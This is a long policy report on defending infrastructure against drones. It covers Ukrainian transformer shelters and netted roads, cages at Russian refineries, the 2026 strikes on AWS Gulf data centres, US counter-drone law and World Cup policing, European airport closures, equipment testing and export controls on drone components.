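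Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber (2025), attributed some of the problems to poor planning. The agency had started the project without targets or an estimate of the people, money and materials it needed. Over 2023 and 2024, drone shelters were on average less than three-quarters complete, and missile shelters less than a quarter.

Officials disagree about how much of the grid now has concrete cover. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukrenergo had covered more than half of its transformers by the end of 2025. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, put the share at one third in November 2026 (*Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах*, Texty.org.ua, 2026). The October 2025 count of 74 falls between these figures. It would be 41 to 46 percent of the 160 to 180 large transformers that Ukrenergo's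 former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, says the company has (*Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity*, Interfax-Ukraine, 2025).

Kudrytskyi adds that the whole set can carry two or three times what Ukraine consumes, so the sheltered ones could supply nearly everyone, but only if they are in the right places. In the Kyiv region, builders had not finished any of 26 planned shelters by mid-November 2026 (Dunina, 2026, *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували*).

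Regional power companies started much later, partly because the regulator that sets their prices had not included any money for shelters. Other countries may have the same rule. Kharchenko told Business Censor that a director who built a shelter anyway would go to prison. In October 2025 the government set aside 5.2 billion hryvnias for more than 100 regional sites, at roughly $1.4 million per contract.

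Ukrenergo has also begun to put equipment underground, which costs tens of millions of dollars per substation. A cheaper version buries only the relay protection, the equipment that detects faults and disconnects damaged lines. Nahorniak says Ukrenergo has built three of these rooms, that they work, and that it needs 84.

### Nets over Kherson's roads

Kherson lies across the Dnipro river from Russian positions, within easy range of FPV drones. The regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, says Russia used 97,000 attack drones against the region in 2025, killing 130 people and injuring 1,195 (Ukrinform, *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region*).

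The military planned to enclose 27 stretches of road, totaling 217 kilometers, in tunnels of netting. MOST, a Kherson news outlet, reported a budget of 261 million hryvnias, or about $28,000 per kilometer, and a workforce of about 400, mostly soldiers. It later reported that 178 kilometers had been installed and that investigators were looking into possible overpayment for nets. *In the Kherson region, over 207 km of anti-drone protection* (Rozgon, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the prime minister put the total at more than 207 kilometers.

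It is harder to tell whether the nets have reduced casualties. Odessa Journal quotes Prokudin as saying that they work, and the head of the city's administration told MOST that they are useful but not full protection. Neither official gives casualty figures for netted roads. A fall in the regional total wouldn't show that the nets were responsible, because the region also jams drones on 15 frequency bands and people may avoid the most dangerous roads. Since crews netted the roads at different times, the region could compare casualties per thousand trips on each road before and after netting. It should do this before paying to net many more kilometers.

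The case for nets is still strong because they also stop drones that jammers can't. Michigan Public (2026) describes Izium, a town covered in netting to protect against FPV drones controlled through fiber-optic cables.

Elsewhere, the program is behind schedule. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026) sets that distance as the goal for the end of the year, but crews built only 1,066 kilometers from January to August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026). In Kherson, city workers can't keep up with demand for nets over courtyards and building entrances. Since August the region has given residents free netting to put up themselves, according to Korabelov.info's *In Kherson, free nets to protect against Russian drones are being distributed* (2026). Handing out nets is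 a very simple form of distributed defense, but a badly hung net can block a fire engine.

### Cages at Russian refineries

Russian oil companies have tried similar structures against much heavier drones. They have put metal frames and nets over storage tanks, pipelines and loading platforms, and in places over whole processing units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025).

Prokopenko (2026), in *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab*, cites an estimate that Russian companies spent about 100 billion rubles (roughly $1.1 billion) on drone defense of all kinds in 2024, and probably twice as much in 2025. Nobody has separated out the cost of cages from that total.

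Cables and nets have had mixed results. In April 2024, steel cables over a distillation column at the Taneco refinery stopped one drone. Militarnyi's *Anti-drone nets saved Russian oil depot* describes another success, but also a depot in the Belgorod region where drones hit fuel tanks despite the mesh. These incidents are too few to establish a success rate, particularly since each side has a reason to publicize different ones.

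The weight of the drones suggests that cages will often fail. UNITED24 Media reports that one manufacturer rates its tank cage for drones of up to 200 kilograms, while a common Ukrainian long-range model weighs 250 to 300. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest oil company can’t stop Ukraine’s drones* summarizes a leaked report in which engineers at Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, turned to barriers because the drones didn't depend on radio signals. The engineers also warned that cages could fail against a second strike, get in the way of firefighters or collapse in bad weather. A wall of shipping containers would have required thousands of containers per site.

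A refinery owner could reasonably put a cage over a column that takes a year to replace. Caging a whole tank farm is harder to justify, because tanks are easier to replace and the owner can keep some empty.

### The Amazon data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. A third strike landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting did more damage, according to The Stack, a technology news site. At one site, the fire department shut off both mains power and the backup generators, according to Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). More than 109 services failed or slowed down,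 and customers spent days moving their work elsewhere.

AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that when one fails, the others take over. This design suits accidents, which rarely happen in two places on the same day. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two that year would be about 0.03 percent. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones together, so their losses are no longer independent. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains.

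The response AWS described in public was to move computing rather than armor buildings. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers to shift their work to other regions. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that AWS helped them do so again after drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site later that month. This makes sense for data, since a copy in Europe is out of a Shahed's range and costs far less than a concrete roof. A hospital or water plant can't relocate this way, but its owner can still check whether the backup is close enough for the same attack to destroy it.

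### An order of work for one site

The owner should start by walking the site with the people who run it and listing every part whose loss would stop the work. For each part, the owner needs to know how long a replacement would take and whether anything else could do its job. The list for an imaginary water pumping station might look like this.

| Part | If a drone destroys it | Time to replace | What to do |
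|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformer | Pumping stops | Months | Gabions now, a concrete shell later, a shared spare |
| Control cabinets | Pumping stops | Weeks | Move them to the basement; keep a copy of the settings elsewhere |
| One of four pumps | Output falls by a quarter | Weeks | Keep one spare |
| Diesel tank for the generator | Backup power fails | Days | Replace it with two smaller tanks, well apart |
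| Offices | Pumping continues | Not urgent | Shelter for the staff, no armor for the building |

The next step is to protect the parts whose loss would shut down the site. Gabions can go up within days, while a concrete shell takes months to design and build. Covering everything is impractical at a large site. The head of the Restoration Agency told an interviewer that enclosing one big thermal power plant would take about five years and cost tens of billions of hryvnias.

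Spares come third, and work well with a shell. If a new transformer takes 30 weeks to arrive and a crew can install a spare in three weeks, the spare cuts the outage by 90 percent. A shell that stops nine hits out of ten cuts the expected outage by the same amount, and the two together cut it by 99 percent. Three weeks is realistic for a practiced crew, since Ukrenergo says in The Gaze that it has moved a reserve autotransformer from another region and installed it in that time.

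A spare transformer has to fit the substation that needs it. The IEA reports that Lithuania gave Ukraine two autotransformers that crews could install immediately because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages, but many other donations needed extra engineering first. Austria's grid operator has reduced its transformers to four standard designs so that one spare can serve many substations. Neighboring utilities could similarly share the cost of a spare, as long as they store it away from the sites it is meant for.

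A backup power supply can be small if it covers only essential work. A hospital in Zhytomyr uses solar panels and 30 kilowatt-hours of batteries to keep its intensive care unit and operating rooms running for several hours.

Screens should be the last protection added at most sites, because they stop only the lighter drones and need constant repair. But at sites within range of FPV drones, a net over the entrance people use every day should go up first.

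### How hardening fails

Protection designed for the standard Shahed warhead may be too weak for the heavier ones that some Russian versions carry. Whenever the army reports a heavier warhead, the owner should have an engineer check the design against it rather than wait for cracks to appear after a hit.

Gaps in roofs are easy to miss from the ground, especially where builders have left openings for cables or cooling air. If the authorities permit it, the owner can photograph the site from above with a small drone and check whether any equipment is visible.

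Transformers contain oil, so fire is a particular danger around them. If the local fire crew can't get a hose to every protected part during a drill, the cage needs a gate. The crew should also know which generators it can leave running safely.

A cover can make maintenance so awkward that people stop doing it. Signs of this include overdue inspections and panels that workers have taken off and not put back. Construction also interrupts service. Ukrenergo had to switch equipment off to build its shelters, so it did the work in two phases, as it explained in hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks*.

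Attackers also move to less protected targets. Nahorniak says that Russia no longer tries to break the concrete shells and instead aims jet drones at transformers protected only by gabions. Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov (2026), in *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України*, counted 76 strikes on Ukrainian energy sites in August 2026, 93 in September and 227 in October. Russia had added smaller substations and even power lines to its targets. Drones are cheap enough to use on such places, which rarely justified an expensive missile.

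This is a success for the owner of a sheltered transformer, but for a ministry choosing which sites to protect, the value of a shelter depends on what the attacker hits instead. The shift probably still makes Russia's strikes less effective, since a small substation serves fewer people than a large one. But concrete can't cover thousands of kilometers of power line. Kurylenko (2026), in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо*, reports that drones with a new warhead are now hitting the pylons, and concludes that the lines can't be fully protected. Money for the lines is better spent on spare pylons, cable and repair crews.

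## Running counter-drone defenses in a city at peace

A Ukrainian crew that sees a Shahed on its tablet can assume it is hostile. Over a city at peace, almost every drone belongs to someone taking pictures, and an officer who brings one down may hurt people it did not threaten. Police therefore put most of their effort into finding out who is flying the drone. In the United States, a new law also lets some local officers stop it.

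### From plan to report

Planning starts weeks before an event. Police choose where to put their sensors, ask the aviation authority to close the airspace, and list the drones allowed to fly, such as a broadcaster's. They also settle who decides to bring a drone down and where it could land without hitting anyone.

*One day protecting the World Cup* (Murray, 2026) follows a US Coast Guard team through a match at Levi's Stadium in California. That morning one sensor was missing from the network because someone had programmed it for another mission. The team fixed it before the fans arrived. During the match, an operator drove a command vehicle to the top of a parking garage to give the sensors a better view.

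For shop-bought drones, radio receivers are the most useful sensors because they can also locate the pilot. The Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* reports that these receivers can identify a drone's make, model, registered operator and takeoff point. Radar, cameras and microphones can't show who launched a drone.

After detecting a drone, the team checks its serial number against the list of permitted flights. The first drone at Levi's Stadium that day was on the list, so the team took no further action. If a drone isn't on the list, operators track its course and look for anything attached to it, while officers on the ground go to find the pilot. At an earlier match, a drone flew straight toward the stadium. Officers reached the pilot within four minutes and learned that he wanted to film the game.

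Even a four-minute response may be too slow. The closed airspace around each stadium had a radius of three nautical miles, or about 5.6 kilometers, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). A quadcopter at 60 km/h takes five and a half minutes to cross that distance, so the officers would arrive in time, but an FPV drone at 120 km/h takes less than three. A drone launched from the parking lot would leave them almost no time. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) reports that the officials running the tournament's air defense expected to have about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone.

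If time allows, police warn the pilot before they interfere with the drone. They may also have to warn the crowd, which is harder because an announcement about a drone could start a crush at the exits. Planners should decide beforehand whether spectators are safer under the stadium roof or outside, and who will tell them where to go.

Mitigation, the American legal term for taking over, disabling, seizing or destroying a drone, comes only after these steps. Afterward the team secures the drone, calls a bomb squad if it carries anything suspicious, and writes a report.

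### The danger of each way to stop a drone

| Means | People below | Other aircraft | Phones and other radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio takeover | Low if the landing spot is clear | Low | Low, because it acts on one drone's link |
| Jamming | The drone may land, drift or fall anywhere | Serious if the jammer also blocks satellite navigation | High |
| Net carried by an interceptor drone | The interceptor or its catch may fall | Adds another aircraft to the sky | Very low |
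| Projectiles | Bullets and wreckage come down | Stray shots | None |

Radio takeover is the safest choice when it works. The equipment decodes the radio link between the pilot and the drone, takes control from the pilot and lands the drone at a chosen spot. The FBI did this more than once near the stadium in Los Angeles. But the equipment can only take over drones that use a radio link, and only models whose link it can decode.

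A jammer blocks the link instead of using it. Many shop-bought drones respond by hovering, landing or flying home, and police can't be sure which. A self-guided drone would keep flying toward its target. A jammer may also disrupt phones, police radios and broadcast equipment in a stadium, and CSIS notes that one agency's jammer can interfere with another's emergency network. Even if the drone was harmless, jamming it could hurt someone by preventing a call for an ambulance.

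Nets avoid the radio problem. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bought a net-carrying interceptor for each World Cup stadium at $1 million apiece. It fires a tethered net and tows the drone away intact. The petty officer in charge of the one at Levi's Stadium, who never launched it, told Murray that he memorized the location of every building and grove of trees because he feared it would crash on people.

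If police shoot a drone flying at 60 km/h 100 meters up, it takes at least four and a half seconds to fall and can travel about 75 meters forward in that time, so they would have to hit it well before it reached the stands. A 1-kilogram quadcopter landing at 65 km/h strikes with about 160 joules, somewhat more than a baseball thrown at 150 km/h. Missiles can do far more damage. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, a missile fired by a Polish fighter jet probably caused the damage to a house in the village of Wyryki, according to Polish officials. Nobody was hurt.

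If a city has only a jammer, officials should consider what the drone could do if left alone. If it is probably filming, jamming it is likely to be more dangerous than letting it fly.

### American law after the SAFER SKIES Act

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies had authority to bring down a drone in the United States. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and DHS for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, gave state and local police and prison agencies the same kind of authority if they met federal conditions. DHS and the Justice Department set those conditions in a joint interim rule on July 1, 2026, during the World Cup. The text is in DHS's *6 CFR Part 124*.

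The rule has two tiers. The lower tier, detection and warning, covers equipment that intercepts a drone's radio signals. Without the rule, using this equipment could break wiretap law. HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026) reports that officers qualify by taking a free online course of about an hour. Radar, cameras and microphones fall outside the rule because they don't intercept communications, so a port or stadium owner can run them without police certification, though a radar needs a radio license.

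Mitigation is the upper tier. Officers must hold a drone pilot's certificate and pass a two-week course at the FBI's training center in Alabama, the only body that can certify them. The certified officer must personally give the command that stops the drone. A supervisor can order the officer not to act, but can't overrule the officer's judgment that the conditions for acting aren't met. Contractors may maintain the equipment but not operate it against a drone. A power company can't hire a private firm to jam drones over its substation, whereas a Ukrainian company with its own air defense team might jam them.

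Before acting, the officer must decide that the drone poses a credible threat, meaning a risk that a reasonable person with the same training could explain from the facts. A pattern of earlier flights isn't enough without some sign that this drone is a risk now. The officer must also use the least disruptive method that will work, and must not act if stopping the drone would endanger the public more than the drone does.

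The government keeps separate lists of approved equipment types and approved products. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that police may use any product of an approved type until the product list has entries for that type. But the temporary radio permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) covers only products on the product list, according to the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. An unlisted jammer could therefore be allowed under the interim rule and still need its own FCC permission. A buyer should get written confirmation on both points before paying.

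| Deadline | What police must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before a planned mitigation operation | Notify the federal agencies |
| 7 days before | Submit a plan signed by a senior official and reviewed by a lawyer |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on mitigation equipment | Tell air traffic control |
| Within 48 hours of acting | Report what happened |
| Within 180 days | Delete intercepted control signals, unless an exception applies |

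Police may proceed if DHS and the Justice Department don't reply to the 30-day notice, since it isn't a request for permission. Police can give shorter notice if they explain why, but they must still finish coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and obtain radio permission. Anyone who knowingly skips the required coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation.

Phone companies think the FCC has moved too fast. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes petitions that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, filed in August. CTIA wants a monitored pilot program first, and a rule that police notify or coordinate with affected networks before jamming. It also argues that Congress never lifted the old ban on deliberately interfering with licensed radio signals. The FCC answers that local police share the federal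 government's immunity when they work under the new law.

CTIA has a motive to protect its members' networks, but its practical request is sensible, because a police department loses little by giving the phone company a number to call if service fails. The department should also check when its radio permission expires. The FCC granted the permission for 180 days on July 2, so it runs out at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it. The underlying authority expires on December 31, 2031, according to FCC (2026).

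### What the rule allows in a surprise attack

The rule normally requires 30 days' notice, but when a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time to coordinate, police may act first and complete the notifications within two hours.

The exception applies only to an agency that already has approved equipment and officers certified for mitigation. A department with only the lower certification can't use it, even if its officers can see an armed drone approaching a school. Under the rule, that ban is absolute. The officers' lawful options are to move people to shelter, look for the pilot and call an agency that can act.

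Few local police agencies can run counter-drone defenses. By July 1 the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). HSToday reports that the government expects about 150 agencies to qualify for drone mitigation within two years, which would be fewer than one in a hundred of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. Even those that qualify may not have enough certified officers to keep one on duty when needed. FedScoop reports that Tampa had one certified officer before the World Cup, and that some departments needed 16 hours of coverage but could manage only six.

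The rule does let a certified agency protect its neighbors under a written agreement. This works well for a planned festival, and a small town would be wise to sign such an agreement before buying its own equipment. It helps much less in a surprise attack, because a team half an hour away will arrive too late if defenders have only 90 seconds to decide what to do.

A site that needs protection all year should therefore use the rule's other provision, a standing plan that police can approve for up to 365 days at a time. With the plan, the equipment and a certified officer in place, police don't need to rely on the emergency exception. This is especially important at unstaffed sites. A drone flying at an empty substation may not pose an imminent risk to human life, even though a power failure could later endanger hospital patients, and an officer shouldn't have to decide in a minute and a half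 whether the exception applies.

Fixed nets are another option. The rule doesn't require certification to put netting on a building, though it does to catch a flying drone by hand.

Infrastructure owners should ask for protection in writing even if they expect to be refused, so that their requests are counted. Twice a year, police agencies using the new authority must report how many requests they received from owners and how many they couldn't meet. The FBI will use those numbers in advising Congress on whether to give owners some authority of their own.

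### The 2026 World Cup

The World Cup, from June 11 to July 19, was the largest trial of this system so far. The rule came so late that most of the local officers involved worked under temporary federal authority. The FAA imposed nearly 250 flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training sites in the 11 American host cities, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reports that the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones by July 15 and that federal agencies seized more than 700.

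The published totals don't separate drones brought down in flight from drones that officers took from their operators. The FBI's director said his people "took down over 700 drones," while an FBI agent quoted by Police1 spoke of seizing drones from operators.

The closest thing to a breakdown is from early July, when DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* reported 1,139 drones detected, more than 300 "mitigated without the use of force," and more than 500 seized. Officials didn't explain the "mitigated" figure, which could mean radio takeovers or could include pilots who landed when an officer told them to. The categories may also overlap, since police could take over a drone and then seize it. If all 300 were takeovers, police stopped about a quarter of the detected drones in flight.

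Other figures suggest a lower share. Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* reports that the FBI used technical means about 175 times against more than 1,400 illegal drones at earlier events, or about one in eight. The same rate at the World Cup would mean about 200 drones stopped in flight. The Miami Herald reports that ground teams in Los Angeles most often dealt with a drone by reaching its pilot. The FBI's Miami office confiscated 54 drones and ticketed 49 operators, according to FLYING's *World Cup matches contend with hundreds of rogue drones, officials say*, so officers there found the operators of most of them. These reports fit an estimate of 200 to 300 drones stopped in flight, with most seizures made on the ground, but the FBI could provide the actual number.

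About 900 of the detected drones don't appear among the seizures. Some pilots probably left before officers arrived, and sensors may have counted some drones twice. Nobody knows how many drones the sensors missed.

The Transportation Department's results and the FBI's published figures contain no mention of a drone that was armed or flew without an operator. DroneDJ describes nearly all the confiscated aircraft as ordinary hobby drones, and police sources in Los Angeles told the Miami Herald that the pilots there didn't seem to intend harm. The tournament is therefore good evidence that police can find careless pilots quickly, but it provides no evidence about pilots who hide or drones that fly preset routes without a pilot. CSIS similarly says the command system had been tested only against hobbyists.

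The most serious drone plot of the summer targeted a different event, a cage-fighting show at the White House in June. Prosecutors charged five men who had allegedly discussed dropping explosives from drones to drive the crowd toward snipers. It remains unclear how close the plan came to an attack. The investigation began when one suspect's mother told the authorities she was worried about her son, who was buying guns. Her report gave police four days' warning, far more than any sensor could have.

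### Why dollars per seized drone is a poor measure

Congress set aside $500 million in 2025 for state and local counter-drone equipment, and the first $250 million went to the World Cup host cities and states. That is about $357,000 for each of the 700 drones seized. Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) reports $14 million in federal money for Kansas City and 16 drones seized there in the first week, or $875,000 per drone.

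These numbers don't measure whether the money was well spent, however bad they look. The equipment will last beyond the summer, and the cost figure leaves out thousands of FBI agents and the more than $150 million that the Coast Guard invested in its own program.

The larger problem is that cost per drone seized makes prevention look inefficient. If a city persuaded every hobbyist to stay home, it would seize nothing and its cost per drone would be infinite. Levi's Stadium had less drone activity than many venues partly because it is near San Jose's airport and local pilots already knew the restrictions. A city that skipped the public warnings and confiscated 200 drones from tourists who didn't know the rules would look much more efficient.

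It is better to compare the $250 million with the losses the equipment might prevent. The Transportation Department values a prevented death at roughly $14 million in its own cost-benefit studies, so the equipment would pay for itself if it prevented 18 deaths over its lifetime, without counting injuries or a panic in the stands. Whether it will do so depends on the chance of an attack and on how well the equipment works against one, and the seizure count can't be used to estimate either.

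A city can cheaply collect more useful figures by measuring how long officers take to reach a pilot, what share of unannounced test flights they detect and how many false alarms occur.

The second half of the money will be spread much more thinly. CSIS reports that it will reach every state and territory, an average of about $4.5 million each. Most states would do better to spend their share on radio receivers and one well-staffed regional team that travels to events than on a few interceptors. So few officers have the certificate that a state could buy interceptors and have nobody to fly them. The grant runs until September 2028 and pays for no upkeep after that, so a city should refuse any equipment it can't afford to maintain in 2029.

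### Europe after the airport closures

On September 22, 2025, reports of drones closed Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours and Oslo's for about three. Similar reports closed Munich's airport on the evening of October 2, stranding almost 3,000 passengers, and again the next night. Brussels's airport closed in November. Denmark's prime minister called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure, but Danish police had not named an operator by the end of the year.

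Governments first responded by making it easier to use force against drones. Lithuania's parliament voted the day after the Copenhagen closure to let the army bring down any drone that violated the country's airspace. In October the German cabinet approved a bill allowing the federal police to use force against drones, including jamming and lasers, and in November it backed a wider role for the army when police need help. Denmark took the simpler step of banning all civilian drone flights for the week of two European summits in Copenhagen, which left police with fewer drones to check.

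The European Union's plans focus on equipment. Its October 2025 defense roadmap proposed a shared network of sensors and counter-drone weapons that would start working by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later. The network is the successor to the "drone wall," and that project's political and technical troubles suggest that cities shouldn't wait for the new one.

The American law gives local police the authority to counter drones, on condition that the FBI trains them. European governments have mostly given that authority to national police and soldiers. National teams get more practice and better equipment, but they have to travel. When drones were reported over Belgian airports and bases in November 2025, Belgium asked for help, and Britain, France and Germany sent specialists, who arrived days after the first airport closures.

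Neither system does much about false alarms, which may be Europe's larger problem. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the trade site Dronewatch reviewed about 60 European incidents from that autumn and found no solid evidence of a drone in most of them. Witnesses at night easily mistake aircraft lights, stars or a police helicopter for a drone, and each news report prompts people to watch the sky. Similarly, the FBI received about 5,000 tips about drones over New Jersey in late 2024 and found only about 100 worth following up.

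False alarms are expensive. London's Gatwick airport closed for much of three days in December 2018, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a culprit, but they arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it and later paid them compensation. EasyJet estimated its own loss at £15 million, which is more than many airports would pay for a good detection system.

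An airport can't ignore reports of drones, because a collision could bring down an airliner. But it can decide in advance what counts as confirmation. After one report from a passenger, it might send a patrol car and a camera operator to look. It might close the runway if a radar track matches a camera image, or if two trained observers in different places see a drone. The airport should also decide what evidence is enough to reopen the runway, since it can't prove that no drone is there. At Gatwick, new sightings kept extending the closure, and some may have been of the police's own drones.

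### Testing the equipment before paying for it

Public test results are scarce and mostly old. The FAA tried detection systems at several American airports in 2016 and 2017. In a 2018 letter to airport operators, it reported that crowded radio spectrum made detecting drones harder and sometimes impossible, and that drones were hard to tell from other objects. In June 2024 the Pentagon sent waves of up to 50 drones against nine counter-drone systems in Arizona and concluded that defenders need several kinds of equipment working together. An EU-funded project called COURAGEOUS has written a standard test method for detection systems and tried it in three countries, but it shares the detailed results with police, not the public.

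The American list of approved products won't fill this gap for everyone, because access is through an FBI portal for authorized users. Approval also mainly shows that a product met the government's conditions, including limits on radio interference, not that it will work beside a particular steel grandstand. DHS's rule lets vendors share general test data that isn't tied to an operation, so a buyer can reasonably ask for it and be suspicious of a refusal.

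The best evidence is a trial at the site. Police can fly their own drones toward it from different directions, on both an event day and a quiet day, without warning the people monitoring the screens. At least a few flights should follow a preset route without a control signal. The rule allows only agencies that are already accredited to run such trials with mitigation equipment, and only on drones they own or have permission to use.

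Twenty flights can expose a bad system, but even if the equipment detects all 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86 percent. The testers should also record how many seconds of warning each detection gave, since detecting a drone ten seconds before it reaches the stands is practically the same as missing it.

Then they should run the system for a week with no test flights and investigate every alert. A sales demonstration lasts an afternoon and rarely includes birds, delivery vans or 60,000 phones. If the system produces 40 false alerts that week, the operators will soon stop reacting to it, and the city should return it.

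## Controlling the export of components

Export controls on components are meant to make drones harder to build, while nets, interceptors and police teams deal with drones that already exist. Mayors can't impose these controls but need to know how much they will help, and national officials have to decide which parts are worth controlling. Controls on Russia have made parts scarcer and more expensive, but Russia still builds far more drones than it did in 2022.

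### How a control works

A government first lists the products it wants to control, describing each by a technical threshold, such as engine power, or by its tariff code, the number customs officers use for that type of product. A company that wants to export a listed product must apply for a license. Officials then check the end user, the person or firm that will use the product. They ask whether the buyer exists, whether it makes anything that needs the part, and whether the quantity is plausible. Exporters who ship without a license or lie on the application risk fines or prison.

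Many countries add a catch-all rule for products that aren't on the list. In Britain, a company needs a license to export an unlisted part if it knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer will use the part for a prohibited purpose (Hayes, 2025). The source is *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). David Hayes, an export-control specialist, wrote half of it, and Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British group that examines weapons wreckage, supplied the other half.

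The best-known list in the Russian case is the Common High Priority list, which the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up together. It has 50 tariff codes in six tiers. Chips come first, followed by radio and satellite-navigation electronics, other electronic parts, bearings and optics, test equipment, and computer-controlled machine tools. The list shows companies and customs officers which goods to check most closely, so that the risk of prosecution outweighs the profit on a small shipment. Hayes points out that it isn't legally a control list, because other rules already restrict everything on it.

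Countries that don't join the controls can undo them, so the last element is pressure on those countries. In December 2023 a US order threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's sales to Russia show that such a threat can reduce trade. A senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association in July 2024. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Indian sales to Russia in one tier of the list rose from $1–10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September.

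*The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modeling study published by the Bank of Finland, finds that tightening controls at home makes evasion more profitable, while sanctions on third parties make re-exporting less attractive. But pressure that works on Indian banks may not work on China, which sells Russia far more and can retaliate.

### Why civilian parts leak

A chip maker typically sells to a large distributor, which sells to smaller ones, which may sell online to anyone. Each sale can be legal, but after three or four the maker no longer knows where the part is, and most parts have no serial number to trace. Checking the buyer of a few cheap chips can also cost the seller more than it earns from the sale.

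CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Many replied that the part wasn't under any control when they sold it. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had knowingly supplied weapons makers. Most of the middlemen were ordinary commercial businesses with no link to a sanctioned government.

The tracing also showed that hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different manufacturers, led back to a handful of large distributors. An enforcement agency with 20 inspectors would therefore do better to send them to those distributors than to spread them over some 300 manufacturers.

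Narrow rules also let components through. A British control on aircraft parts, which dates from the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, applies only to Iran. According to Hayes, companies that don't trade with Iran often treat these parts as uncontrolled and don't record which ones the rule covers. This is legal, but a foreign customer who resells a part can then plausibly claim not to have known it was controlled.

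### What the trade figures show

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers have to use other countries' records. Risinger and colleagues at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, add up what those countries report selling to Russia under the 50 codes. They use United Nations data and fill gaps with Chinese customs figures.

Russia's imports of listed goods fell to well under half their prewar value soon after the invasion. China then replaced part of the loss, but the total has not returned to its prewar level, even though a wartime arms industry needs more of these goods. Direct sales from the countries that impose the controls have almost ended. China's share of reported supplies rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent. Bloomberg's sources put China's share of restricted critical technology at nearly 90 percent, according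 to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

These figures undercount Russia's imports. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's listed goods in 2023, reports no usable data, and other countries have a reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions. But the unreported trade would have to be very large to reverse the result. If reported imports were at 45 percent of the prewar level and actual imports were a quarter higher, they would still be only 56 percent of that level.

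The fall in imports was uneven. Before the war Russia bought its most sensitive chips mainly through the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month, and it seems to have stockpiled them in December 2021, when the figure reached $63 million. Hong Kong later became the main source but hardly replaced what the Dutch suppliers alone had sold. Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia now imports more than before the war, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the second edition of the same series. This failure is serious because a machine tool can keep making parts for years after a control closes the gap.

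In the French policy brief *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully made up the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products. This may be consistent with the KSE result, because the brief counts products and KSE measured imports in dollars. Russia could replace 33 products out of 50 and still see the total value of its imports fall by half if the 17 it couldn't replace included the most valuable chips. The two studies also use different product lists.

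### What Russia pays

Prices are a second way to test whether an export control works, since a buyer who can shop anywhere shouldn't have to pay extra. Published markups range from under 50 percent to about 300 percent because they are based on different comparisons.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute | Russia's price for Chinese goods against what China's other customers pay | About 300% more in 2025 |
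| KSE Institute | Russia's price from all suppliers against the world price | Less than 50% more for most of the war |
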